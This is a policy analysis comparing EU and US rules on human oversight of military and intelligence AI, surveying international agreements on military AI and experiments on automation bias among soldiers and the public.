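The Pentagon's position can be defended on democratic grounds, because voters choose the president and Congress passes the laws, while nobody elected the managers of an AI company. A supplier that could withdraw a model during an operation might also put soldiers at risk. But "all lawful purposes" means in practice whatever the executive considers lawful, and courts may never see a secret programme. A company may also know better than its customer where its model is unreliable.

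Contracts are nonetheless a weak way to set such limits. A supplier may be unable to see how an agency uses its model on classified networks, and the agency can switch to a competitor that accepts the agency's terms. Nguyen concludes that the dispute left open whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress should set the limits, and argues that it should be Congress. A treaty would be another way to set them. If it banned a particular use, that use would no longer be among a party's lawful purposes, whichever company supplied the model.

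NSPM-11 requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted inconsistently with the memorandum's policies, including subcontractors. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year, but must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not mention contractual limits on use. It does bar companies from having the ability to "prevent use of" a system, which clearly covers a technical kill switch, and an agency could argue that it also covers a contractual veto. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects agencies to turn all four pillars into contract requirements, so the terms they write may clarify whether contractual vetoes are allowed.

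### Continuity or a loss of safeguards

Horowitz, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense, sees "more continuity than change" in NSPM-11. Experts from both parties have long argued that people must remain responsible for military AI, and the memorandum keeps that principle. Horowitz also thinks updating Directive 3000.09 is sensible given how fast the technology has moved, though the update's value depends on what it contains. But Horowitz cautions that an accountability system works only if the people running it respect checks and balances, and doubts that this White House does.

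EPIC interprets the same memorandum as removing safeguards. The memorandum requires respect for civil liberties but gives agencies little guidance on how to provide it, and it contains no replacement for the 2024 framework. *Speed Over Caution* (2026), in Small Wars Journal, similarly describes a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. But Rocco, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomed the updated policies and the investment in technical talent.

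Horowitz and EPIC disagree less than it seems, because Horowitz mainly describes principles and EPIC describes rules. EPIC is right about the rules, since an intelligence analyst in 2025 could look up a list of things the agency must not do with AI, while NSPM-11 contains only the short list in its fourth pillar. Horowitz's reading holds up better for weapons, because NSPM-11 ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09 but did not itself change it.

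The gap could be temporary. NSPM-11 orders the Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office to issue a policy on AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements. The policy should be as consistent as appropriate with M-25-21, the budget office's guidance for civilian agencies, which sets its own minimum practices for high-impact AI. If the new policy adopted those practices, it would restore part of what the framework provided.

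### The overdue directive

NSPM-11 gave the government 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to produce the revised Directive 3000.09, the governance policy and a classified annex on sensitive matters. The Pentagon had not published a new directive by late September, and there was no public sign of one in early December, so the 2023 version appears to remain in force. It is unclear whether the governance policy has appeared. Because the annex is classified, the public cannot learn from it what limits apply to intelligence agencies, even if it was finished on time.

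The Pentagon has been reorganising itself to use more autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to start operating. According to the memo, the secretary is expected to delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation. The command's mission is to build and sustain uncrewed systems rapidly and at scale. This will test a review process that depends on a few senior officials considering each new weapon twice.

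The new directive may not last long once it appears, because NSPM-11 requires the Pentagon to review it every year. A treaty based on Directive 3000.09 would have to specify a version, and would keep that version's standards even if the United States later abandoned them.

### What Congress might make permanent

A statute would be harder to replace than a directive. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft of the annual defence authorization bill, which sets policy for the Pentagon. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the senior review into law, and would add that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". O'Shaughnessy and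 Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, had promoted a provision to keep lethal force under human authority.

The committee's text is more specific than the directive about what human judgement needs. Systems would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them
- include a way to intervene or terminate the action, and a fail-safe that permits manual control
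- give the people in control adequate data for monitoring
- keep records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets

The directive treats operator supervision as a feature of some autonomous weapons. The Senate text would make the ability to supervise a general requirement, though a person would still not have to approve each strike. Its record-keeping requirement could matter even more. The directive calls for technology that relevant personnel can audit, while the Senate text, like the AI Act's logging duties, would require records that investigators could use.

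The text would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which can reveal faults before anyone is hurt. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to ensure that weapons work as expected against adaptive opponents, even though the department's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

The text would prohibit the use of autonomy or AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not stop AI from choosing nuclear targets, so a president could personally decide to launch while relying on a target list that software had produced. A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban the use of AI to choose nuclear targets.

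The committee's text largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It is less specific about domestic surveillance than several bills by individual Democrats, so it would do little to replace the lost rules for intelligence. Another bill in the U.S. Congress would define an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention. The directive's definition requires a weapon to both select and engage targets, so the bill would also cover weapons that only find targets by themselves.

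For the House's own version, a House Armed Services subcommittee draft included sections on updating the policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems and on deploying AI models rapidly. In October, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urged Congress in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* to include strong safeguards in the final bill.

On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text that drew on its own June bill and the bill the House passed in July. The House released a version the same day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* reported that the two still differed. The research provisions of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) include autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships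 and a pilot programme on data security for AI. They are much narrower than the Senate committee's rules on human judgement, and it is uncertain whether the final act will contain those rules.

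## How do the EU and US approaches differ?

The EU has detailed rules that regulators and courts can enforce, but they don't cover AI used only for military or national security purposes. The United States has written rules for those uses, but the executive can rewrite them and outsiders can't enforce them. This contrast is mostly right, but it overstates how secure the EU's rules are and how complete the US rules are.

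| | EU AI Act | US directive and memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force and repeal | Binding law; Parliament and Council must agree any change | Executive orders to agencies; the president or defense secretary can replace them |
| Who is bound | Companies and public bodies, outside the excluded uses | The Pentagon and other national security agencies; suppliers through contracts |
| What triggers the duty | A high-risk use or product | For senior review, an autonomous weapon; for the memorandum, any national security AI |
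| What the overseer must be able to do | Understand, monitor, interpret, reject and stop | Exercise "appropriate" judgement; read the controls and switch functions on or off |
| Who checks the overseer | Regulators, and sometimes courts | Senior officials, who report to Congress |
| What an affected person can claim | A complaint to a regulator; an explanation of some decisions | Nothing under either document |

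### Repeal and enforcement

NSPM-11 rescinded its predecessor in one sentence. Changing the AI Act takes a vote in the European Parliament and the agreement of member states' governments. Even so, the Parliament and Council amended it less than two years after it entered into force, before most of the high-risk duties had started to apply.

The US executive also has less freedom than the table suggests. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes how Congress has used successive annual defence acts to monitor the Pentagon's use of Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. Until the end of 2029, it must also report every year on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. The 2026 act requires it to notify the committees within 30 days of waiving the directive, giving the reason, the weapon and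 the expected duration. The notice must be unclassified but can have a classified annex.

These duties require the Pentagon to inform Congress after the event but don't let Congress block a weapon. The Pentagon also need not send another notice if a waiver outlasts its expected duration. Still, some people outside the executive now receive information that used to be very hard to get. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 congressional research report, according to which no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review seven years after the directive created it. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons.

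Members of the public have a stronger position under the AI Act. Article 85, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, lets anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act complain to a regulator, even if they are not the victim. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. Enforcement against the state is less certain. Under the full text in AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), each member state decides how far regulators can fine its public authorities, so a police force might face no fine.

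### A tool that recommends targets

Suppose a company sells an army a program that combines drone video with phone data and proposes buildings to strike. A staff officer accepts or rejects each proposal, and an aircrew carries out the strikes.

If the army belongs to an EU member state, the AI Act does not apply to the program at any stage. Because the company sells the program only to armed forces, the Act does not require the company to design it for oversight. The Act also does not require the army to train the officer or keep logs. The law of war and the country's own rules still apply.

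In the United States, the program probably falls outside Directive 3000.09 because it only produces a list for people to consider, so it would need no senior approval before development or use. That would change if the Pentagon connected the program to drones that attacked the proposed buildings without waiting for the officer, since the combination would be an autonomous weapon.

More general US rules do cover the program. NSPM-11 makes the commander answerable for its use. The Department of Defense's 2020 ethical principles, which the directive restates, require relevant staff to understand the AI they use and be able to deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. The 2026 defence act also requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. But Basumallik and colleagues point out that a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department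 use it each year. A program used by a targeting cell of 40 people could escape the assessment, however many strikes it influenced. None of these rules gives the officer a minimum time for each building or a right to see the underlying data.

Similar programs are already in use. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that the Pentagon relied heavily on AI decision support to plan strikes in the war in Iran. He says that many specialists contribute to conventional planning and check one another's work, whereas it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached its plan. A House draft of the 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon write rules for AI that recommends or materially influences decisions on the use of force. Clark calls this a "big change", which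 supports the view that the current directive doesn't cover such programs.

If the officer approves the wrong building and a family dies, the survivors have no claim under either regime and would have to base any claim on other law. They could not complain under Article 85 because the Act would not apply, so there would be no infringement to complain about. NSPM-11 expressly creates no enforceable rights.

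The US rules therefore require senior officials to give two approvals for a drone that chooses on its own which tanks to attack, but none for a program that proposes hundreds of buildings a day as targets, as long as a person accepts each one.

### A tool that ranks travellers

Suppose an intelligence service builds a program that scores air passengers by their routes, bookings and contacts, so that analysts can investigate those with the highest scores. The service later lends it to the border police, who use the scores to decide whom to question. The example is plausible, since the civil liberties group Statewatch lists the detection of "irregular travelling patterns" among the potential police uses of AI in Europe, although it knew of no actual use when it wrote.

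The AI Act does not apply as long as the service uses the program only for counter-terrorism. Directive 3000.09 does not apply either, because the program is not a weapon. Until June 2026, the Biden framework would have required a US agency to assess, test and oversee the program if it classified people as suspected terrorists. Under NSPM-11, the general requirement that AI be controllable and the ban on unlawful surveillance remain. Neither regime has a specific rule on what the analyst must check before opening an investigation, unless the US government has issued the new policy that NSPM-11 ordered.

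In the EU, even a brief loan brings the program under the Act. The text in AGORA classifies a program as high-risk if it assesses the security risk posed by people entering a country. The exception for systems that pose no significant risk does not apply, because the program profiles individuals.

The border police would then need trained overseers with the authority to disregard a score. They would have to keep logs, assess the program's effect on fundamental rights before using it, and register it in a non-public part of the EU database. The data protection authority or a similarly independent body would regulate them. A passenger they turned away because of a high score could complain and, unless other laws restricted the right, ask for an explanation.

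However, the high-risk duties don't start until 2 December 2027, so police who borrowed the program today would mainly have to observe the Act's prohibitions, such as the ban on using a profile alone to predict that someone will commit a crime. They might also argue that the program was already in service before the duties started, which would give them until August 2030 to comply. That argument is doubtful because the earlier use was outside the Act.

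Secrecy is a further problem. The police must make sure that the program complies, but the intelligence service may refuse to release the technical documents they would need. The service could avoid the issue by keeping the program and sending the police only a list of names. But if the police then questioned those people about ordinary visa offences, it is unclear whether the program's use would still be "exclusively" for national security.

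In the United States, the outcome would depend on whether the program was classified as well as on its purpose. For high-impact uses, the civilian guidance, M-25-21, requires human oversight and, where appropriate, a way to appeal. It does not cover national security systems, which under federal law include systems that agencies keep classified at all times. A program that remained classified could therefore fall outside the guidance even if border officers used it on ordinary travellers. A passenger could still sue under the Constitution or a privacy statute, but would first have to discover that the program existed.

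### What a treaty could borrow

The EU's list of abilities would make the US standard of "appropriate" judgement more specific. An officer who glanced at each building proposed as a target and pressed "accept" might satisfy the US standard. The EU list would at least require that the officer be aware of automation bias and able to interpret and reject the proposal. A treaty would have to drop the list's qualification "as appropriate and proportionate", or governments would regain the discretion that the list was meant to limit.

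Some of the abilities would need adapting. An officer can stop a recommendation only until the weapon reaches its target. Removing a name from the traveller list does not override the program if the service has already sent that name to allied agencies, so an analyst's power to reject a result must include a way to recall it.

The best part of the US approach for a treaty to adopt is the review of weapons before fielding. Under the AI Act, providers themselves check most systems on the sensitive-use list, and Article 2, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, generally exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market. The US review starts before formal development, when changing a design costs less. It is repeated if the algorithms or targets change substantially, which suits software because it changes often. But a treaty should extend the review to targeting and intelligence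 programs, and should not leave it entirely to the department that wants the system. It is hard to judge how well the US review works, because the public record doesn't show whether it has ever stopped a weapon. A partial remedy could be to report on reviews in the same form as the waiver notices sent to Congress, which combine an unclassified explanation with a secret annex.

Command accountability should transfer easily, because every army has commanders and every agency has a head. The House draft improves on NSPM-11 here because, according to Basumallik and colleagues, it would require procedures to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and terminating each use of force. For the traveller program, a treaty would also have to settle whether the intelligence service or the border police answers for mistakes made after the loan.

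The duties that the EU attaches to selling AI products do not suit a treaty on military and intelligence AI. Few governments would let a consumer-product regulator inspect classified software. Armed forces and intelligence services also write some of their own programs, so a treaty's duties should start when a system is developed or used rather than when it is sold.

Presidential discretion wouldn't work in a treaty either. The US executive can waive the senior review, and NSPM-11 requires the directive to be reexamined every year. Both powers are normal in an internal policy, but a treaty that let each party do the same would soon stop binding any of them. How a government uses such discretion also depends on its priorities, and Defense Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy memo of January 2026 contained the line "speed wins". A treaty could allow emergency exceptions, but its text would have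 to define them.

A treaty also cannot simply adopt the American category of weapons that need review. Just Security says that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and people often confuse it with related terms, so the parties would need their own definition.

### Is this a world standard?

Advocates who say that the EU and the United States "lead" on human oversight may only be describing the preferences of two powers. Domestic rules don't bind other countries, and they become evidence of customary international law only as part of a widespread practice that states follow because they believe the law requires it. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the US directive is good evidence of that belief, because the Act excludes military and intelligence AI and the directive is a policy that the Pentagon can waive.

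The EU and the United States differ even in how they regulate civilian AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that the EU had one law covering many sectors, while the United States had no broad federal AI law. The United Kingdom, like the United States, was moving cautiously, and China had adopted rules for particular technologies, influenced by national security and economic goals.

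A treaty could still borrow a well-drafted clause, but these differences affect which clauses other states are likely to accept. The review before fielding resembles the weapons review already required of parties to Additional Protocol I, and the law of war already holds commanders responsible for some crimes by their subordinates. The five abilities come from an EU product law that most countries had no part in writing, so their supporters would have to defend them on their merits.

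Countries only partly agree on how to define AI. The AI Act's definition closely follows one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. By May 2025, the OECD's AI principles had 47 adherents, including the United States and the EU but not China or Russia. NSPM-11 uses an older definition from US law, which refers to "human-defined objectives", while the OECD's version also covers systems whose objectives are implicit.

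## What have states already agreed?

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI and human rights is a binding treaty that uses the OECD's definition of AI, but it excludes defence and lets governments exempt national security. States have also made several agreements that cover military AI, none of them legally binding. Separate talks on autonomous weapons take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

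### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe (2024) opened the convention for signature in September 2024. The EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan, had taken part in the negotiations. Parties must ensure that AI used by public authorities, or by companies acting on their behalf, is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also address the risks from other companies' AI, but they can choose how.

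The convention has little detail on human oversight. Article 8 calls for "adequate transparency and oversight requirements tailored to the specific contexts and risks". It contains nothing like the AI Act's five abilities, so a party might comply without giving anyone the power to reject a system's output. According to the convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), parties can even use non-binding guidance to carry out their obligations.

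The convention is more specific about remedies. If the use of an AI system violates someone's human rights, that person should be able to complain to an authority and get enough information to contest the decision. An intelligence service would find this form of outside review harder to accept than Article 8.

### The exclusions for security and defence

The convention does not cover national defence at all. Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though a government could still choose to apply it to its intelligence service.

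The exemption is conditional, applying "with the understanding that" the exempt activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the country's democratic institutions. The explanatory report adds that security measures interfering with human rights must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society.

This condition mostly repeats duties that states already have under other treaties, and it is unclear what would happen if a government ignored it. A lawyer could argue that a government that carries out unlawful surveillance loses the exemption and has to apply the whole convention. But the convention's wording, "with the understanding that", is weaker than "provided that". The explanatory report uses the word "must", but it is not an authoritative interpretation of the convention.

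The convention would not cover the army's program for proposing buildings as targets, because it is a matter of national defence. The program that ranks air travellers would be exempt while an intelligence service used it against terrorism, but probably not once the border police used it. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the convention covers dual-use systems and ordinary law enforcement as long as national security interests are not at stake. In practice, the government that wants to use the program would be the first to judge whether those interests are at stake.

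### How the exemptions came about

The Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defence because the organisation's founding statute places defence outside its scope, and the drafters copied the statute's wording. The organisation was therefore never a likely forum for a treaty on military AI.

The statute has no such rule for national security, and the organisation's main treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, applies to security services. The explanatory report does not identify the governments that wanted the exemption. The EU had an obvious reason to accept it, since its legislators were excluding national security from the AI Act at about the same time. An EU document reproduced by EU Monitor mentions the two exclusions together and cites the EU's lack of power over its members' national security.

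During the negotiations, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2023) argued that a blanket exemption was unnecessary. Human rights treaties already allow governments to restrict some rights for national security if the restrictions are clearly set out in law, necessary and proportionate. The explanatory report contains almost the same tests but only describes them as requirements of other treaties, whereas ECNL wanted the AI convention itself to apply.

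Critics repeated the objection after the first states signed. SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci, a legal expert at ECNL, as saying that the convention's principles and obligations were "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that it was doubtful whether anyone could enforce them. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reports that Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group pointed out that, because of the national security exemption, the convention would not affect Israel's use of AI to select targets in Gaza. Removing the exemption would not change this, because the exclusion of defence would still apply.

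Defenders of the exemption make two main arguments. The first is that human rights law still applies to exempt activities. This has some force in Europe, where people can take a government to the European Court of Human Rights over surveillance, but less in the United States or Israel, which are outside that court's jurisdiction. The second is that states would not join without an exemption. SecurityWeek, though critical, accepts that such clauses are "necessary to satisfy multiple national signatories". But even with the exemption, very few signatories have ratified the convention.

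### Weak enforcement and slow ratification

Each party must set up or designate an independent body to oversee compliance at home, and give it the powers, expertise and resources it needs. Parties must also report to a conference of all parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. They settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The convention creates no international inspectorate or court and contains no sanctions. Lawyers at Bird & Bird, quoted in Computer Weekly, said the lack of strict enforcement criteria could limit the convention's effect.

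The independent national body is the strongest part of this system, and a treaty on intelligence AI could include a similar body. But under this convention, the body oversees compliance with obligations that do not apply to exempt intelligence services.

In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories to the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*: the EU and 20 states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Israel. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, so it was four short. If the last of those four arrived in December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

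No EU member state had signed separately, although only those governments could make commitments about their own intelligence services.

### The US-led Political Declaration

The non-binding Political Declaration covers military AI, which the Council of Europe's AI convention left out. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, up from 32 in November 2023, according to the State Department's list. China and Russia were not among them.

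The declaration calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and guard against automation bias. It also calls for safeguards against failure, such as being able to disengage or deactivate a system. These measures resemble parts of the AI Act's list of abilities and apply to decision-support systems as well as weapons. The declaration doesn't require a person to approve each strike or cover civilian intelligence agencies. The first version, from February 2023, called on states to keep people in control of actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons, but the final version dropped this.

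The declaration's current status is uncertain. The Trump administration does not seem to have withdrawn from it, but has declined to support later texts on the same subject. This is a general weakness of political declarations, which depend heavily on the continuing interest of the government that promotes them.

### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Each summit has produced a non-binding document. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, compares support for these documents. *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Foreign Ministry, has a later list of endorsements for the third.

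| Summit | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, 2026 | 45 | No | No |

The third document, *Pathways to Action*, is the most useful of these non-binding texts for a treaty on human oversight. It states that decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement" (REAIM, 2026), and that the degree of human involvement should depend on factors including the operational context, the system's capabilities, and the operator's training and fatigue. Fatigue is a sensible addition because an officer who has spent ten hours accepting or rejecting buildings as targets may have every power on the AI Act's list but be too tired to use them properly.

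The document also recommends legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, a structured training period before operational use, audit trails and incident reporting. It encourages clear chains of command and suggests digital forensics to help investigators establish who was responsible.

However, the document only invites states to do these things. It sets no minimum for human involvement and bans no use of AI. States are to share information about their oversight arrangements and legal reviews voluntarily, and only where consistent with national security. An expert commission set up through REAIM had recommended a binding agreement on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a network of experts. RSIS points out that the document includes none of these.

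Russia, India, Israel, Poland and the three Baltic states are also missing from Spain's list. France, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons, endorsed the document.

Factors other than the text itself may explain the low number of endorsements. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reported that only about a third of the countries attending agreed to it at the summit. Several attendees and delegates said tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS also blames lost momentum after the summit was delayed from 2025. It rejects the suggestion that states had moved on to a rival process at the UN, because the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the UN resolutions on military AI.

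### Resolutions of the UN General Assembly

General Assembly resolutions on these subjects are recommendations and do not bind states, even those that vote for them. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on a draft before the full Assembly does, and the two vote counts usually differ a little.

| Subject | Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
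| Autonomous weapons | Assembly, 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| Autonomous weapons | Assembly, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| Military AI | Committee, 2024 | 165 | 2 | 6 |
| Military AI | Committee, 2025 | 166 | 5 | 5 |
| AI in nuclear command | Assembly, 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 |

The resolutions on autonomous weapons have asked for fairly little. The first requested a report on states' views, according to the United Nations. Russia and India voted against it, while China and Israel abstained. The second created a new UN forum for discussion, as Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) explains. In May 2025, 96 states attended the consultations that followed.

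The third resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025, resolution 80/57), stresses "the importance of the role of humans in the use of force". It asks the CCW's parties to finish drafting elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation", but it does not start those negotiations or order more consultations in the Assembly. Stop Killer Robots called this "a modest approach" in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

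Support for UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons has stayed high. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* appears to refer to the autumn 2026 vote. But a government can vote for a resolution without accepting any limit on its weapons, so the vote totals are poor evidence of how many states would join a treaty. In November 2026, the CCW's parties agreed only to further talks, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

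The resolutions on military AI are broader and include decision-support systems. In 2024, only North Korea and Russia voted against the draft in committee, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The United States supported that draft but opposed the 2025 resolution, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). The 2025 resolution led to three days of informal discussion in Geneva in June 2026, which Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes as the first such gathering under UN auspices.

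Mexico's nuclear resolution was the most divisive. It demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" when states integrate AI into nuclear command, control and communication systems. According to the United Nations, nine states voted against it, including the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea. RSIS says that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained. RSIS thinks nuclear-armed states do not want anyone to place conditions on how they deploy their arsenals.

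### What the United States and China have said

A year before that vote, the United States and China had endorsed a similar principle themselves. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed at their November 2024 meeting in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting, but they did not sign a joint agreement.

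The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the UN resolution also covers the systems that carry warnings to leaders and orders to the forces. A president who personally decided to launch, relying on an AI system's mistaken warning of an attack, would not violate the Lima statement. This difference may partly explain why neither country voted for the resolution.

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Axios, September 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). According to China's account of the talks, the two countries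 should keep AI "always under human control".

The Shenzhen statement most relevant to a treaty came from the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. If Bessent's description is right, the agreement extends well beyond nuclear weapons. But without an agreed text, nobody can tell whether "involved" means approving each strike, supervising a weapon, or deciding to deploy it. Requiring a human to approve each strike would be stricter than current US policy, which lets approved autonomous weapons attack without further human input.

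### Where agreement is broadest

Governments agree most readily when a text is voluntary or does not apply to their security services. In February 2026, the same month as the A Coruña summit, 86 countries signed a declaration in New Delhi calling for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI. Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026) reports that the United States and China were among them. The declaration highlighted voluntary initiatives and contained no concrete commitments to regulate AI. The United States and Israel have also signed the Council of Europe's binding convention, which does not require them to change anything in their armed forces or intelligence services.

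A voluntary text doesn't always win support. The United States refused to support either the A Coruña document or the nuclear resolution, although both are non-binding. The nuclear vote is better evidence that governments resist limits on their own forces, because the resolution contained a specific demand and no nuclear-armed state supported it. The A Coruña result is harder to interpret because of the diplomatic tensions at the time.

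Intelligence has received much less attention than weapons. The Political Declaration and the REAIM documents deal with military AI, the UN resolutions concern weapons and armed forces, and the Council of Europe convention lets each government exempt its national security work. A binding treaty on both military and intelligence AI would therefore create obligations that none of these agreements contains.

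## Does human oversight prevent errors?

A binding treaty on human oversight would do little good if the overseers failed to notice the AI's mistakes. They may miss them because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendations too readily. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject good recommendations because a machine produced them. An officer with either tendency could still comply with a rule that only required a human decision.

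### Identifying aircraft with AI advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz is the former Pentagon official who saw continuity in NSPM-11. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as extensively tested or still in testing. They also randomly varied whether the advice was right.

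People changed their answer after 23% of the recommendations. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% at its peak among people with a middling amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little familiarity makes people overconfident in AI and more familiarity corrects this. But some of the advice was right, so changing an answer wasn't always a mistake. The participants were also members of the public, who got barely half of their practice rounds right.

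*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 702 of these people, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets did the same task in May 2025. The table covers AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
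| The same, as a share of trials with wrong advice (model estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of all trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to follow bad advice. They also changed their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, a distinction that hardly affected the public.

The study can't show that training produced this pattern, although training ought to have that effect. The cadets' figure in the first row comes from just 20 trials, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. The cadets who did also performed much better than the public in the practice rounds, although adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap. The last row probably exaggerates distrust of AI, because the number of trials suggests that it includes people who agreed with the AI from the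 start and so had no answer to change.

The task also differed from a targeting cell's work because participants gave an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer reviewing proposed targets sees the machine's answer first. The experiment could not measure the other form of automation bias, in which people fail to act because the system has raised no alarm.

### Soldiers deciding on strikes

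*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, comes closer to real targeting. The researchers built a replica of an AI decision-support system that armed forces use to select targets and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns against relying too much on one study.

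This is good evidence against the common assumption that soldiers approve whatever a computer recommends. It is weaker evidence that they catch errors, because the reported result concerns how willing people were to approve strikes, not how often they spotted a wrong target. Detailed explanations that make officers trust AI as much as they trust a human analyst are useful only if the AI deserves that trust. Participants in a study also don't face the pressure of war or the fatigue of reviewing their hundredth target of the day.

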